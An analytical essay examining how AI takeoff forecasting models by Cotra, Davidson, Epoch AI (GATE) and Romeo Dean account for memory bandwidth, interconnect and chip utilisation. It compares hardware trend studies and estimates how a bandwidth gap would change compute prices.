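One of Davidson's figures may already include a discount for idle hardware. In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, he argues that running a model with the brain's computing power would cost about $10 an hour, because an Nvidia A100 costs about $1 an hour to rent and produces about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Nvidia rates the chip at about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, so his figure is roughly a third of its peak. The estimate of the world's FLOP, by contrast, assumes perfect utilisation.

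The FTM also lets developers use the surplus. A model that thinks for longer, or writes many answers and picks the best, can match one that had more training. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thinks such methods could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and including them brings his best-guess date forward by about five years.

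Davidson measures the tradeoff between training and inference compute entirely in FLOP. A model generating one token at a time is more likely to be limited by bandwidth than a model in training, so a FLOP of inference may need more hardware than a FLOP of training. If so, the methods Davidson describes would save less than he estimates.

### Compute for experiments

The FTM assigns some tasks in goods production and hardware research to machinery that neither people nor AI can replace. In software research, which needs experiments as well as ideas, the compute used for experiments plays this role. Davidson notes that a limited supply of this compute could become a bottleneck.

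Bandwidth would matter more here as takeoff proceeded. While researchers are scarce, losing some experimental compute slows software progress relatively little. Once there are billions of AI researchers, experiments are the scarce input, so a drop in the useful work each chip does slows progress more. Slow links between servers would slow progress less than slow memory would, since many experiments fit on a few chips, though tests of very large models do not.

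Software can also make up for poor bandwidth, because engineers can rewrite a program to do more arithmetic on each byte it moves. Davidson's definition counts this as software progress, since he says that doubling software has exactly the same effect as doubling physical FLOP, and a program that keeps twice as much of the chip busy has that effect. However, his best evidence for the pace of software progress misses such gains. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved every 16 months. This measure does not capture the improvement when a program performs the same FLOP in half the time.

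Davidson forecasts a slower rate, a doubling every 2.5 years, because he expects algorithms for general AI to improve more slowly than those for narrow benchmarks. This cautious rate leaves some room for both gains and losses in utilisation that the measurements miss.

### The published sensitivity analysis

Davidson tested how much each parameter mattered by moving it from a conservative to an aggressive value while keeping the others fixed. He concluded that these seven mattered most for takeoff speed, in descending order:

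1. The compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The penalty for parallel research, meaning how far doubling the effort falls short of doubling progress.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than other work.
6. How strongly the cognitive tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back research.
7. How far longer thinking can replace training.

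The returns to hardware research, r, are not on the list. This is probably because better FLOP/$ supplies only about a sixth of the initial growth in effective compute (see the growth rates above), and extra research spending takes years to show up in the cumulative total. If a bandwidth shortfall acted only by lowering r, it would probably change takeoff speed less than any of the seven listed.

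This is fairly weak evidence that bandwidth is unimportant, because Epoch AI, which coded the FTM and ran the simulations, calls the exercise "a superficial sensitivity analysis" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Moving one parameter at a time also misses the effects of changing several together. The 10,000 random simulations vary many parameters at once, and so account for uncertainty about hardware progress that Cotra's single growth rate left out, but they also have no parameter for data movement.

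Davidson's case for a slow takeoff includes some hardware objections. Returns to hardware research may be diminishing fast, software progress may depend on hardware progress, and the chip supply chain is so complex that factories may struggle to expand. These objections concern how much arithmetic a dollar buys and how many chips the world can make. A reviewer answering the *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* named the FLOP gap as the most important parameter. The gap measures how much effective compute takeoff requires, whatever hardware supplies it.

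Lowering r would also represent a bandwidth problem imperfectly, because it reduces the FLOP available for training, for running models and for experiments by the same proportion. Slow links between servers would mainly slow the largest training run, while slow memory would mainly slow models that generate text. To represent those differences, the FTM would need a separate utilisation rate for each use of compute, and the rate for the largest run would have to fall as the run used more chips.

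## How do GATE and later models treat bandwidth and networking?

GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model, extends Davidson's framework by calculating AI spending within the model. Its equations have no variable for memory bandwidth, interconnect or utilisation, but its limitations section lists data movement as a possible barrier to very large training runs. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) measures most chips by their arithmetic performance but uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run.

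### From investment to automation

In GATE, an imaginary decision-maker called a "social planner" controls all of society's resources. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research to make consumption over time as valuable as possible.

Hardware research raises H, the hardware efficiency, measured in FLOP per year per dollar. With the default values in *GATE*, H grows at this rate each year:

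growth rate of H = 0.192 × H^(−0.0769) × (annual research spending in dollars)^0.14 × L

L is the share of the distance from H's starting value to its physical ceiling that remains, measured in OOMs. H starts at 10¹⁸ and the ceiling is 10²³, so L falls from 1 to 0 as H rises by five OOMs. At the initial research budget of $100 billion a year, H grows by 27.5% a year and doubles about every 2.5 years, the rate Cotra assumed. Spending ten times as much on research raises the growth rate by only 38%. Halfway to the ceiling, H would grow by about 9% a year on the same budget, and the planner would have to spend more than 3,000 times as much to restore the original rate.

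Chip purchases then add to the world's stock of compute, which loses 30% a year to failures and obsolescence:

yearly change in stock = investment × H − 0.3 × stock

"Investment" here means what remains after adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding the supply chain quickly. At the default settings, these costs raise the price of chips to 2.3 times the ordinary price when buyers replace the 30% lost each year, and to ten times when they buy as many chips in a year as the world already has.

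Effective compute is the usable part of this stock multiplied by software efficiency. The limit on how much heat the Earth can shed makes some of the stock unusable, but only at levels far above today's. Better algorithms improve every installed chip, while better hardware improves only new chips. The planner divides effective compute between training and inference, and the training share accumulates into the largest training run.

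The size of that run determines the share of tasks AI can do. The share starts at 10% and reaches 100% at 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP, a figure Epoch AI took from Cotra's work. With the default settings, it starts to rise at about 10³⁰·⁶ effective FLOP and then gains about 15 percentage points per order of magnitude. If slow memory or links halved the FLOP that a run performed, the run would lose 0.3 orders of magnitude, which would reduce automation by four to five percentage points.

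### An H100 that never waits

H starts at 10¹⁸, Epoch AI's figure for a $30,000 H100 that runs at peak speed all year. An appendix uses a price of $40,000, which gives 8 × 10¹⁷ and also rounds to 10¹⁸. At Cotra's utilisation of one third, H would start at about 3 × 10¹⁷. Users can enter that or any other value between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ in GATE, but starting lower would barely change H's growth rate.

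The price covers only the chip. In the same section of *GATE*, Epoch AI explains that large training runs cost more because they also need cooling, power equipment, fast interconnects and other things. The calculation of H omits these costs, so the model overstates how much arithmetic a dollar buys in a large cluster. If they added a constant fraction to the cost of every chip, including them would lower the level of H but not its growth rate. However, networking may cost more per chip as clusters grow, because connecting more chips can require extra layers of switches and cables.

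Other parts of the calibration also measure hardware by its arithmetic performance. Epoch AI estimated the $100 billion research budget by extrapolating from the spending of Intel, TSMC, AMD, Nvidia and ASML, none of which is mainly a memory maker. It took the returns to that research from Davidson's estimate that FLOP/$ doubles 5.2 times for each doubling of cumulative spending, so any bias in his figure from ignoring bandwidth carries over to GATE. Because Epoch AI also assumed that research dollars buy progressively less research effort, each doubling of spending yields only about 1.8 doublings of H in the long run and far from the ceiling.

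Epoch AI derived the ceiling by multiplying an estimate of the most FLOP that conventional chips could ever perform per joule by the number of joules a dollar might one day buy, then spreading the result over ten years. The FLOP-per-joule estimate is for 4-bit arithmetic, while the H100's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is for 16-bit. Epoch AI's 16-bit estimate is about 16 times lower, which would put the ceiling near 10²². Epoch AI notes that other bottlenecks may hold chips back before they reach the energy limit. Memory bandwidth is an obvious candidate, though Epoch AI doesn't name it there.

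### A single stock of compute

GATE's adjustment costs are the closest thing in its equations to a cost of building large clusters. They rise when the world buys chips quickly relative to its existing stock, but networking gets harder as more chips work on one job, which can happen even if the world buys no new chips.

GATE's planner can move existing compute from inference to training without any penalty. In the default settings, the largest training run starts at 5 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the world has about 10²⁸ effective FLOP a year for inference. Moving half of that into training for a year would make the largest run about a hundred times bigger. Davidson's best guess was that the largest run's share of the world's chips would grow by a factor of ten every two years, so he would expect this step to take about four years. GATE therefore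 makes a stronger assumption about networks than Davidson did, because it lets every chip in the world join the same run immediately with no loss of efficiency.

Treating compute as one stock also hides differences within the supply chain. Epoch AI based the speed of adjustment on 635 chip factory projects, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years on average, depending on the region. Processor factories, HBM factories and network equipment suppliers could each expand at a different pace. In GATE they all expand together, and a shortage of one raises the price of compute without changing the ratio of FLOP to bytes.

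### Exchanging inference for training

Like Davidson's model, GATE lets extra inference stand in for training. It counts that inference as if it had enlarged the training run:

capability in effective FLOP = training FLOP × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

The multiplier is how many times more inference the model uses than the minimum it needs, and m is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of inference that replace one OOM of training. Epoch AI's example is a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP with an inference multiplier of 100. With m equal to 2, the model performs like one trained on 10³⁰ × 100^(1/2) = 10³¹ FLOP. The default settings allow a multiplier of up to 100,000, which is equivalent to about 2.5 OOMs of training.

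The planner uses the extra inference compute only on tasks that need it. If a task requires a training run of 10³¹ FLOP and the largest run is 10³⁰, the model can still do the task, but each copy uses 100 times as much inference compute. This limits the number of "digital workers" on the task, which GATE calculates by dividing the inference compute assigned to the task by the compute needed to match one human worker's output.

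The easiest tasks require 10¹⁵ FLOP per worker per year and the hardest 10²⁴, before any penalty for a small training run. The hardest task would therefore occupy about 30 H100s per digital worker at peak speed, or about 300 at 10% of peak.

If data movement made training less efficient, AI would be able to do a smaller share of tasks in GATE, and if it made inference less efficient, fewer digital workers would be available for each task. GATE's exchange formula treats a FLOP of inference as equivalent to a FLOP of training, although on real chips the two can need very different amounts of bandwidth.

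The effect on investment is harder to predict than in Cotra's or Davidson's model, because a planner who got fewer useful FLOP per dollar would have less reason to buy chips but would also need more of them to reach a given level of automation. According to the announcement of *GATE*, AI investment at the default settings immediately reaches about 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic.

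### The limits that Epoch AI acknowledges

In *GATE*, Epoch AI notes that its measure of effective compute omits "serial vs. parallel constraints". Serial work has to happen in order, so adding chips does not speed it up. In an appendix, Epoch AI explains that engineers can divide each training step among many chips, but the steps must run in order because each one starts from the parameters the last one produced.

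The limitations section cites a 2024 paper in which Ege Erdil, who initiated GATE, and David Schneider-Joseph found that data movement and latency (the delay before data arrives) can severely limit training beyond roughly 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that automation could come earlier or later than its single measure suggests. Limits on data movement alone would make it later.

These limits overlap with the range that matters most in the model. Full automation requires 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP. If inference contributes its maximum of 2.5 OOMs, the training run has to supply 10³⁴. At the default ceiling on software efficiency, 10,000 times its 2025 level, the run would need at least 10³⁰ physical FLOP, which is within the range Erdil and Schneider-Joseph identified. If software had improved only a hundredfold by then, the run would need 10³² physical FLOP, which is above their range.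 GATE's equations count all of these FLOP in full.

Epoch AI's suggestions for future work on GATE mention energy, chip manufacturing and "infrastructure bottlenecks", but not memory or networks. Its online documentation describes the model's simulations as conditional forecasts that assume AI improves only through more physical computation and better algorithms. On that reading, GATE projects what would happen if data movement never became a constraint, and offers no evidence about whether it will.

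One of the reviews that Epoch AI published does not discuss data movement either. The reviewer mostly wanted a richer account of how people and AI work together, but also asked how inference costs scale with model size and pointed out that the largest models usually have the highest prices per token. GATE assumes that a larger model can do hard tasks with less inference, which could be true if it solved them in fewer steps. A full answer would have to include bandwidth, since the chip usually has to read more parameters per token when the model is larger.

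### AI 2027 and H100-equivalents

*AI 2027* is a scenario of very rapid AI progress, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its estimates of how much compute the world and the leading AI company would have came from a forecast by Romeo Dean. Unlike GATE, the forecast tracks particular chips and suppliers, and it covers less than three years.

Dean measures chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's total processing performance (TPP) by that of an H100. TPP, which US export controls also use, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For the H100, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Counting bits keeps less precise arithmetic from inflating the score, but TPP does not depend on memory or interconnect. An H200 therefore counts as one H100e despite its faster memory, and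 Google's TPU v6e counts as 0.92 despite its much slower memory.

Dean projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. He gets this rate by multiplying a 1.35-fold annual gain in performance per unit of silicon area by 1.65-fold annual growth in the total area of AI chips produced. He also expects the leading company's share of the stock to rise, so its compute grows about 3.4-fold a year.

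In Dean's forecast, HBM limits how many chips the industry can make. He estimates that processor factories will have spare capacity until 2027, but that HBM production and advanced packaging, the process that connects a processor to its memory, will not. He expects manufacturers to roughly double the capacity of each every year, then lowers that growth rate to 1.65 times a year because newer designs are harder to make.

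These two growth rates imply that bandwidth could lag behind arithmetic, though Dean doesn't say so. If the supply of HBM stacks grows 1.65-fold a year while total arithmetic grows 2.25-fold, arithmetic per stack rises by about 35% a year, or about 2.5-fold in three years. Machine balance would rise just as fast if bandwidth per stack stayed the same. Newer generations of HBM are faster, so the real increase would be smaller, but an H100e in 2027 may not come with an H100's bandwidth.

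Dean converts H100e into training FLOP by assuming that training achieves 40% of peak. This is close to Cotra's one third, and both stay fixed as training runs grow. If utilisation fell from 40% to 20% over three years, the leading company's useful compute would grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold.

### Where Dean counts bytes instead

Dean considers TPP a strong proxy for inference as well as training, but he uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI researchers the leading company could run. He expects the company to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. This would take 6% of the company's compute, mostly on chips specialised for inference.

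Memory bandwidth can limit how fast each copy of a model runs. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can read all of it about 42 times a second. If a model's parameters fill that memory and the chip has to read them all to generate each token, no copy can produce more than about 42 tokens a second, or around 30 words, however many FLOP/s the chip has. Batching lets the chip serve more copies at once but doesn't make any of them faster. To reach 500 words a second, engineers would have to spread the model over many chips, so that each had less to read, or use chips that keep the parameters in faster memory.

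Specialised chips also make Dean's 6% harder to interpret. A chip designed for bandwidth may do little arithmetic for its price, so it could account for a larger share of the company's budget than of its H100e total.

The forecast adds up the chips that a company owns or rents, regardless of where they are. The *AI 2027* scenario assumes that its fictional leading company connects its campuses with billions of dollars' worth of fibre-optic cable, so that bandwidth between them is not a bottleneck. However, the forecast doesn't require every chip to work on the same training run. Dean expects training runs to use about a fifth of the leading company's compute in 2027, or three to four million H100e.

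The AI Futures Project released a more formal simulation, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. Like GATE, it multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute, but it treats compute for training, experiments and running AI programmers as separate inputs. A forecaster could therefore lower the figure for one use without changing the others, which Davidson's model does not allow. The AI Futures Model's main equations have no variable for bandwidth or networks.

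Forecasters can now use units other than H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI estimates the total HBM bandwidth that manufacturers ship with AI chips by multiplying the number of chips sold by the bandwidth of each. This is harder than counting H100e, because Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together. The two chips have the same peak FLOP/s but different bandwidths, so Epoch AI had to model how quickly buyers moved from the H100 to the H200. In November 2026 it also introduced an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as their FLOP/s. It was still reporting shipments of Google's TPUs in H100e that month.

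### The models side by side

The table separates what each model's authors state about data movement, what their equations or numbers imply, and what they leave out.

| Model | Stated | Implied | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Training achieves a third of peak; better communication is one source of cheaper compute | Utilisation stays the same as runs grow | Any loss if bandwidth falls behind arithmetic |
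| Davidson (2023) | Engineering barriers slow the rise in the largest run's share of chips | Chips in one run work as well together as apart | A separate trend for bandwidth per dollar |
| *GATE* (2025) | Interconnect adds to the cost of clusters; data movement may limit runs beyond 10²⁸–10³¹ FLOP | Chips run at peak speed, and all of them can join one run | Memory bandwidth and utilisation |
| Dean (2025) | Training achieves 40% of peak; HBM limits chip production; inference for AI researchers depends on memory bandwidth | Arithmetic grows faster than the number of HBM stacks | Any change in utilisation as runs grow |
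| AI Futures Model (2025) | Training, experiments and AI programmers have separate compute inputs | A bandwidth penalty could differ between uses | A variable for bandwidth or networks |

The similarities between the rows are weak evidence that data movement is unimportant, because the models are not independent. GATE takes its training requirement from Cotra, and its FLOP gap and returns to hardware research from Davidson, who took his long-run hardware prices from Cotra. An error in how Cotra or Davidson measured hardware progress would carry over into GATE, and comparing the three forecasts would not reveal it.

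## Have memory and networks kept pace with arithmetic, and what does a gap cost?

Memory bandwidth per chip has grown more slowly than peak FLOP/s for decades. Two studies estimate the difference over ten years at about 4x and about 23x. Since 2022, however, the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips companies buy has grown at least as fast as their total FLOP/s, because designers put more HBM on each chip and buyers paid for it. Forecasters need the combined price of FLOP/s and memory bandwidth, which falls more slowly than the price of FLOP/s alone, though this difference is much smaller than the per-chip hardware gap.

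### Two estimates of the memory gap

William Wulf and Sally McKee named the problem the "memory wall" in 1995, and Gholami and colleagues retell their argument. Suppose a processor does one operation per cycle and finds 80% of its data in fast on-chip memory but fetches the other 20% from main memory. If a fetch takes more than five cycles, fetching takes longer than arithmetic, and a faster processor would not finish any sooner. Wulf and McKee expected the problem to grow because processor and memory speeds both rise exponentially but at different rates, which makes the ratio between them rise exponentially too.

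Gholami and colleagues measured how quickly server hardware improved from 1998. Over 20 years, peak FLOP/s rose 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold. Their fitted growth rates are 3.0x, 1.6x and 1.4x every two years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 accelerators commonly used in machine learning experiments between 2010 and 2023. Peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. Compounding both sets of rates over ten years gives very different gaps.

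| | Gholami and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Server hardware over 20 years | 47 AI accelerators, 2010–2023 |
| Growth in peak FLOP/s over a decade | 243x | 20x |
| Growth in memory bandwidth over a decade | 10x | 5.4x |
| Gap after a decade | 23x | about 4x |

The studies differ by a factor of two on bandwidth and by a factor of twelve on arithmetic. The most likely reason is the number format. Epoch AI's trend tracks 32-bit arithmetic, but since about 2016 AI chips have done most of their work on 16-bit numbers in specialised matrix units. On the same chip, these units run 16-bit arithmetic about eight times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on average, and about 15 times as fast on the H100. Epoch AI reports this gain separately from its trend. Gholami and colleagues credit 16-bit arithmetic with a more than tenfold increase in computing capability, and a series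 that tracks peak speed across formats includes that increase.

A tenfold jump is large enough to explain the disagreement. It would raise Epoch AI's gap from about 4x to 38x if it all fell within one decade, or to about 12x in each decade if it were spread over two.

The samples also start with different kinds of hardware. Gholami and colleagues begin with a general-purpose processor of the 1990s and end with AI accelerators. They note that today's general-purpose processors have about a tenth of the peak FLOP/s of accelerators, which devote less space to on-chip memory and more to arithmetic. The switch to accelerators therefore adds another large one-time gain. All 47 chips in Epoch AI's sample are AI accelerators.

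Epoch AI's rate is better for forecasting steady progress within one number format. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found the same doubling time when measuring 16-bit instead of 32-bit speed. Further jumps in speed are possible because chips now also handle 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, but each reduction leaves fewer bits to remove.

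Even the smaller gap is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that FLOP/s doubles every 2.1 to 2.6 years and bandwidth every three to five years. The extremes of these ranges imply a gap of 1.4x to 7x after ten years. Neither study's bandwidth rate describes latency, which Gholami and colleagues say has been even harder to improve.

### Links between chips

There is less evidence on interconnect. Gholami and colleagues found that link bandwidth grew 1.4x every two years, or doubled about every four, which would put it about 45x behind arithmetic after a decade. Epoch AI collected the link speeds of 45 accelerators but did not estimate a growth rate from them.

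Its data show why a single rate would mislead. PCI Express, the standard connection between a processor and other parts of a computer, went from 32 gigabytes per second on AI chips in 2011 to 128 in 2023. That is a doubling every six years, while 32-bit FLOP/s would have risen about 37-fold over the whole period at Epoch AI's rate. But Nvidia's own link, NVLink, carries 900 gigabytes per second on the H100 (counting both directions, so twice the one-way speed in the earlier table of hops). That is 28 times the 2011 PCI Express figure, or a doubling every 2.5 years, almost as fast as arithmetic.

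Much of that gain came from replacing a general-purpose connection with a dedicated one, and it applies only over short distances. NVLink joins the eight H100s in a server at full speed and can reach nearby servers, but traffic over longer distances uses conventional networks, which chips reach through PCI Express. The slowest trend therefore applies to the long-distance connections that the largest training runs depend on.

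### Total bandwidth since 2022

A per-chip trend leaves out how many chips people buy and which ones they choose. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, about as much as 21 million H100s, and that this total has grown 4.1x a year. When Epoch AI varied the versions of each chip it assumed, the growth rate ranged from 4.0x to 4.5x.

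Over roughly the same period, the arithmetic capacity of the world's AI chips grew 3.3x a year (range 2.7x to 4.1x), according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI data. The central estimates imply that bandwidth per FLOP/s rose by about a quarter each year. The ranges meet at the edges, so bandwidth and arithmetic capacity may have grown equally fast, but the estimates don't suggest that bandwidth fell behind.

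The switch from the H100 to the H200, which has 76% more memory and higher bandwidth, is part of the explanation. Epoch AI infers from news reports and export rules that the H200 made up about 5% of the two chips' combined shipments in the second quarter of 2024, 55% by the fourth quarter and 85% in the first quarter of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6x in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6x. Agentic inference means running models that carry out long tasks in many steps. The 4.6x figure comes from Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for communication between chips, so the difference can't be attributed to memory alone.

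These growth rates include a surge that has since passed. Quarterly sales of AI chips, measured in computing power, grew roughly 6x in 2023 and have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Projecting 4.1x annual growth in HBM bandwidth would mean extrapolating from the boom that followed ChatGPT.

### The memory shortage

Memory bandwidth kept up because companies spent more on it. Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon paid for the components of their AI chips. The share spent on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, while the share spent on the processor's own silicon stayed at 13–14%. Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two thirds of the increase. The shares are rough. At the extremes of the estimated cost ranges,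 HBM's share could have been as high as 62% at the start of the period or as low as 54% at the end, so the rise is likely but not certain.

Supply was also tight. Epoch AI estimates that the same four companies used more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the output of the most advanced processor factories. Those factories mostly made chips for other products and could have made more AI processors by making fewer of those chips. There was much less spare memory to put beside the processors. Epoch AI concludes that memory and packaging were the main limits on AI chip production that year, which agrees with Dean's forecast.

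HBM production is also hard to expand. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, a gigabyte of HBM takes four times as much manufacturing capacity as a gigabyte of standard memory, so making more HBM leaves less capacity for other memory. The HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, and prices spiked in early 2026. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that the memory shortage will last until at least the end of 2027.

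A shortage differs from slow technical progress because new factories can end it. Two or three years of scarce memory would hardly matter over Cotra's horizon of several decades, but they would matter more in a model where the whole takeoff lasts about three years.

### The price of usable compute

The models multiply dollars by FLOP per dollar, so a gap in hardware matters to them only if it changes what a dollar buys. Suppose that a job needs a fixed amount of arithmetic and a fixed amount of data movement. Its cost is then the sum of the two:

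relative cost after t years = (1 − s) × 2^(−t/a) + s × 2^(−t/b)

In this formula, s is bandwidth's initial share of the cost, a is the number of years the cost of arithmetic takes to halve, and b is the number for bandwidth. The table uses a = 2, b = 4 and s = 20%.

| Years | Arithmetic | Bandwidth | Total | Fall in price | Fall if bandwidth kept pace | Bandwidth's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
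| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | – | – | 20% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.3x | 4x | 33% |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 10x | 16x | 50% |
| 16 | 0.003 | 0.0125 | 0.016 | 64x | 256x | 80% |

After eight years, the price of the job has fallen tenfold instead of 16-fold, and bandwidth makes up half of the remaining price. The shortfall is 0.2 OOMs, about as much as Cotra's budget grows in half a year. Progress slows gradually because the price falls at the average of the rates for arithmetic and bandwidth, weighted by each input's current share of the cost. The price halves every 2.2 years at first, every 2.7 years by year eight, and eventually every four years.

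The tenfold figure assumes that designers change the mix. At first, 80 cents of each dollar buys arithmetic and 20 cents buys bandwidth. If designers kept that split for eight years, a dollar would buy 16 times as much arithmetic but only four times as much bandwidth, and the job would run only four times as fast. If they spent 50 cents on each, a dollar would buy ten times as much of both. Rebalancing recovers much of the loss but not all, because money spent on bandwidth can't be spent on arithmetic.

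The same formula narrows the disagreement between the two hardware studies. If the cost of each input falls at the rate its performance per chip rises, and bandwidth again starts at 20%, Epoch AI's rates imply that the price of the job falls 13-fold in ten years instead of 20-fold. With the rates from Gholami and colleagues, it falls 45-fold instead of 243-fold. Hardware gaps of 4x and 23x therefore make the job about 1.6x and 5.4x (0.2 and 0.7 OOMs) more expensive than it would be without them.

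The starting share matters nearly as much as the rates. HBM is now 63% of component costs, and with s at 63% the price in the first example would fall only 5.5-fold in eight years. But the full bill also includes the designer's profit, servers, networks and electricity. If components made up 30% of the bill, memory would be about 19% of it, close to the 20% in the table. Some of that memory would be needed just to hold the model, however fast the chip had to read it.

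Recent cost data roughly match the example, in which the ratio of bandwidth cost to arithmetic cost rises 19% a year. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the ratio of spending on HBM to spending on processor silicon rose 16% a year, from about 3.7 to about 4.8. The match is partly a coincidence, because the real ratio reflects a shortage and a move to chips with more memory as well as differences in technical progress.

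Modelers can represent a bandwidth shortage by holding the price of bandwidth constant for a time. If that price stayed flat for two years while the cost of arithmetic halved, a job that initially spent 20% of its budget on bandwidth would become 40% cheaper, instead of 50% cheaper if both prices had halved.

Reading from off-chip memory also uses far more electricity than arithmetic. Patel and Singh put one 64-bit read at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. The figures come from an old manufacturing process, but they explain why a job that frequently rereads its data costs more to run and takes longer.

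### How much of this the models already count

FLOP/$ already reflects memory prices because it divides a chip's arithmetic by the price of the whole chip. When HBM becomes more expensive, FLOP/$ improves more slowly. In the eight-year example, a chip with the 50/50 split has ten times the FLOP/$ of the original, and the job is also ten times cheaper, so the index is accurate. A chip that kept the 80/20 split would have 16 times the FLOP/$ but finish only four times as much work per dollar. FLOP/$ is therefore a good price index as long as designers keep the machine balance constant.

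Memory and networks did not keep pace with arithmetic between 2010 and 2023. FLOP/$ for AI chips doubled every 2.1 years, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the bandwidth of each chip took about twice as long. The chip with the highest 32-bit FLOP/$ in the dataset was AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming graphics card. Epoch AI warns that some chips with strong FLOP/$ may lack the interconnect or reliability for large clusters. Since 2022, HBM totals suggest that the balance between memory and arithmetic has held or improved, so the defence is stronger for those years.

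Designers also plan to keep adding memory. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* (2026) predicts that the average custom AI chip will carry almost five times as much HBM by 2028. The forecast covers capacity, which usually rises with bandwidth but not always in proportion. Gholami and colleagues would go further and give up some peak FLOP/s for larger memories and better caches, as general-purpose processors do.

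Software can also reduce the number of bytes that a job moves. To cancel the gap, engineers would have to halve the bytes per FLOP every 5.2 years at Epoch AI's hardware rates, or every 2.2 years at those of Gholami and colleagues. They have matched the faster pace for one kind of traffic, the rereading of the key-value cache. This cache stores data about every earlier token, and a language model rereads it for each new token it writes. According to Patel and Singh, the standard design stores a separate set of this data for each part of the model's attention mechanism, and later designs share or compress it. For 128,000 tokens, the cache takes up 68.7 gigabytes in Meta's Llama 2 7B, which uses the standard design, and 17.2 gigabytes in the slightly larger Llama 3 8B, which shares the data within groups of these parts. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, cuts the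 cache about tenfold compared with the standard design of 2017, a halving roughly every two years.

Longer texts have offset some of the gain, since the cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The savings also don't reduce traffic from the model's parameters, the other big source. Engineers shrink the parameters by storing them in three or four bits instead of 16. This can cut parameter traffic by a factor of four or more while the chip still calculates with 16-bit numbers, so it raises the FLOP per byte.

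Lowering the precision of the arithmetic too doesn't help in the same way. Going from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers doubles how many numbers memory can deliver each second, but chips with 16-bit matrix units raised their arithmetic speed about eightfold. Jobs ran faster, but arithmetic pulled further ahead of memory. There is also little precision left to remove. Gholami and colleagues say that 4-bit inference is now fairly easy and anything lower is hard. They also say that training below 16 bits has been difficult, though recent methods mix 16-bit numbers with 8-bit and even 4-bit ones.

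Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them can reduce a training job's memory use up to fivefold while requiring 20% more arithmetic. A forecaster who counts only FLOP would record the extra arithmetic but not the memory savings.

Takeoff models count byte-saving methods as software progress, and so risk counting them twice. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* lists latent attention among the innovations that illustrate how models become three times cheaper to develop each year. If some of this progress only keeps chips busy as memory falls behind, a model that adds all of it to peak FLOP/$ includes the software gain without subtracting the hardware loss it offset. For a job at the edge of being bandwidth-bound, the overcount could reach 0.06 OOMs a year at Epoch AI's hardware rates and 0.14 at those of Gholami and colleagues, compared with 0.48 OOMs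 a year for a threefold software gain. The error disappears if the forecaster measures software progress only in FLOP, because byte savings then do not count as progress.

### How the forecasts did

In 2025, John Crox published a report card comparing Davidson's model with what had happened since, using Epoch AI's data. Astral Codex Ten applies most of the report card's criticisms to Cotra as well. Both forecasters underestimated growth in effective compute, which was about 10.7x a year, the product of 3.6x from physical compute and 3.0x from better algorithms.

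Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. The forecasters expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%. Their forecasts of spending and FLOP/$ were fairly close. They also left out the length of training runs. Developers trained for longer, which raised the size of the largest run without requiring faster chips or better networks.

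Astral Codex Ten gives 3.6x a year as both the forecast for total growth and the measured growth in physical compute, and one of the two is probably a mistake. Cotra's long-run rates for spending, FLOP/$ and algorithms multiply to about 2.5x a year. Compared with those rates, algorithms account for a little over half of the shortfall in orders of magnitude.

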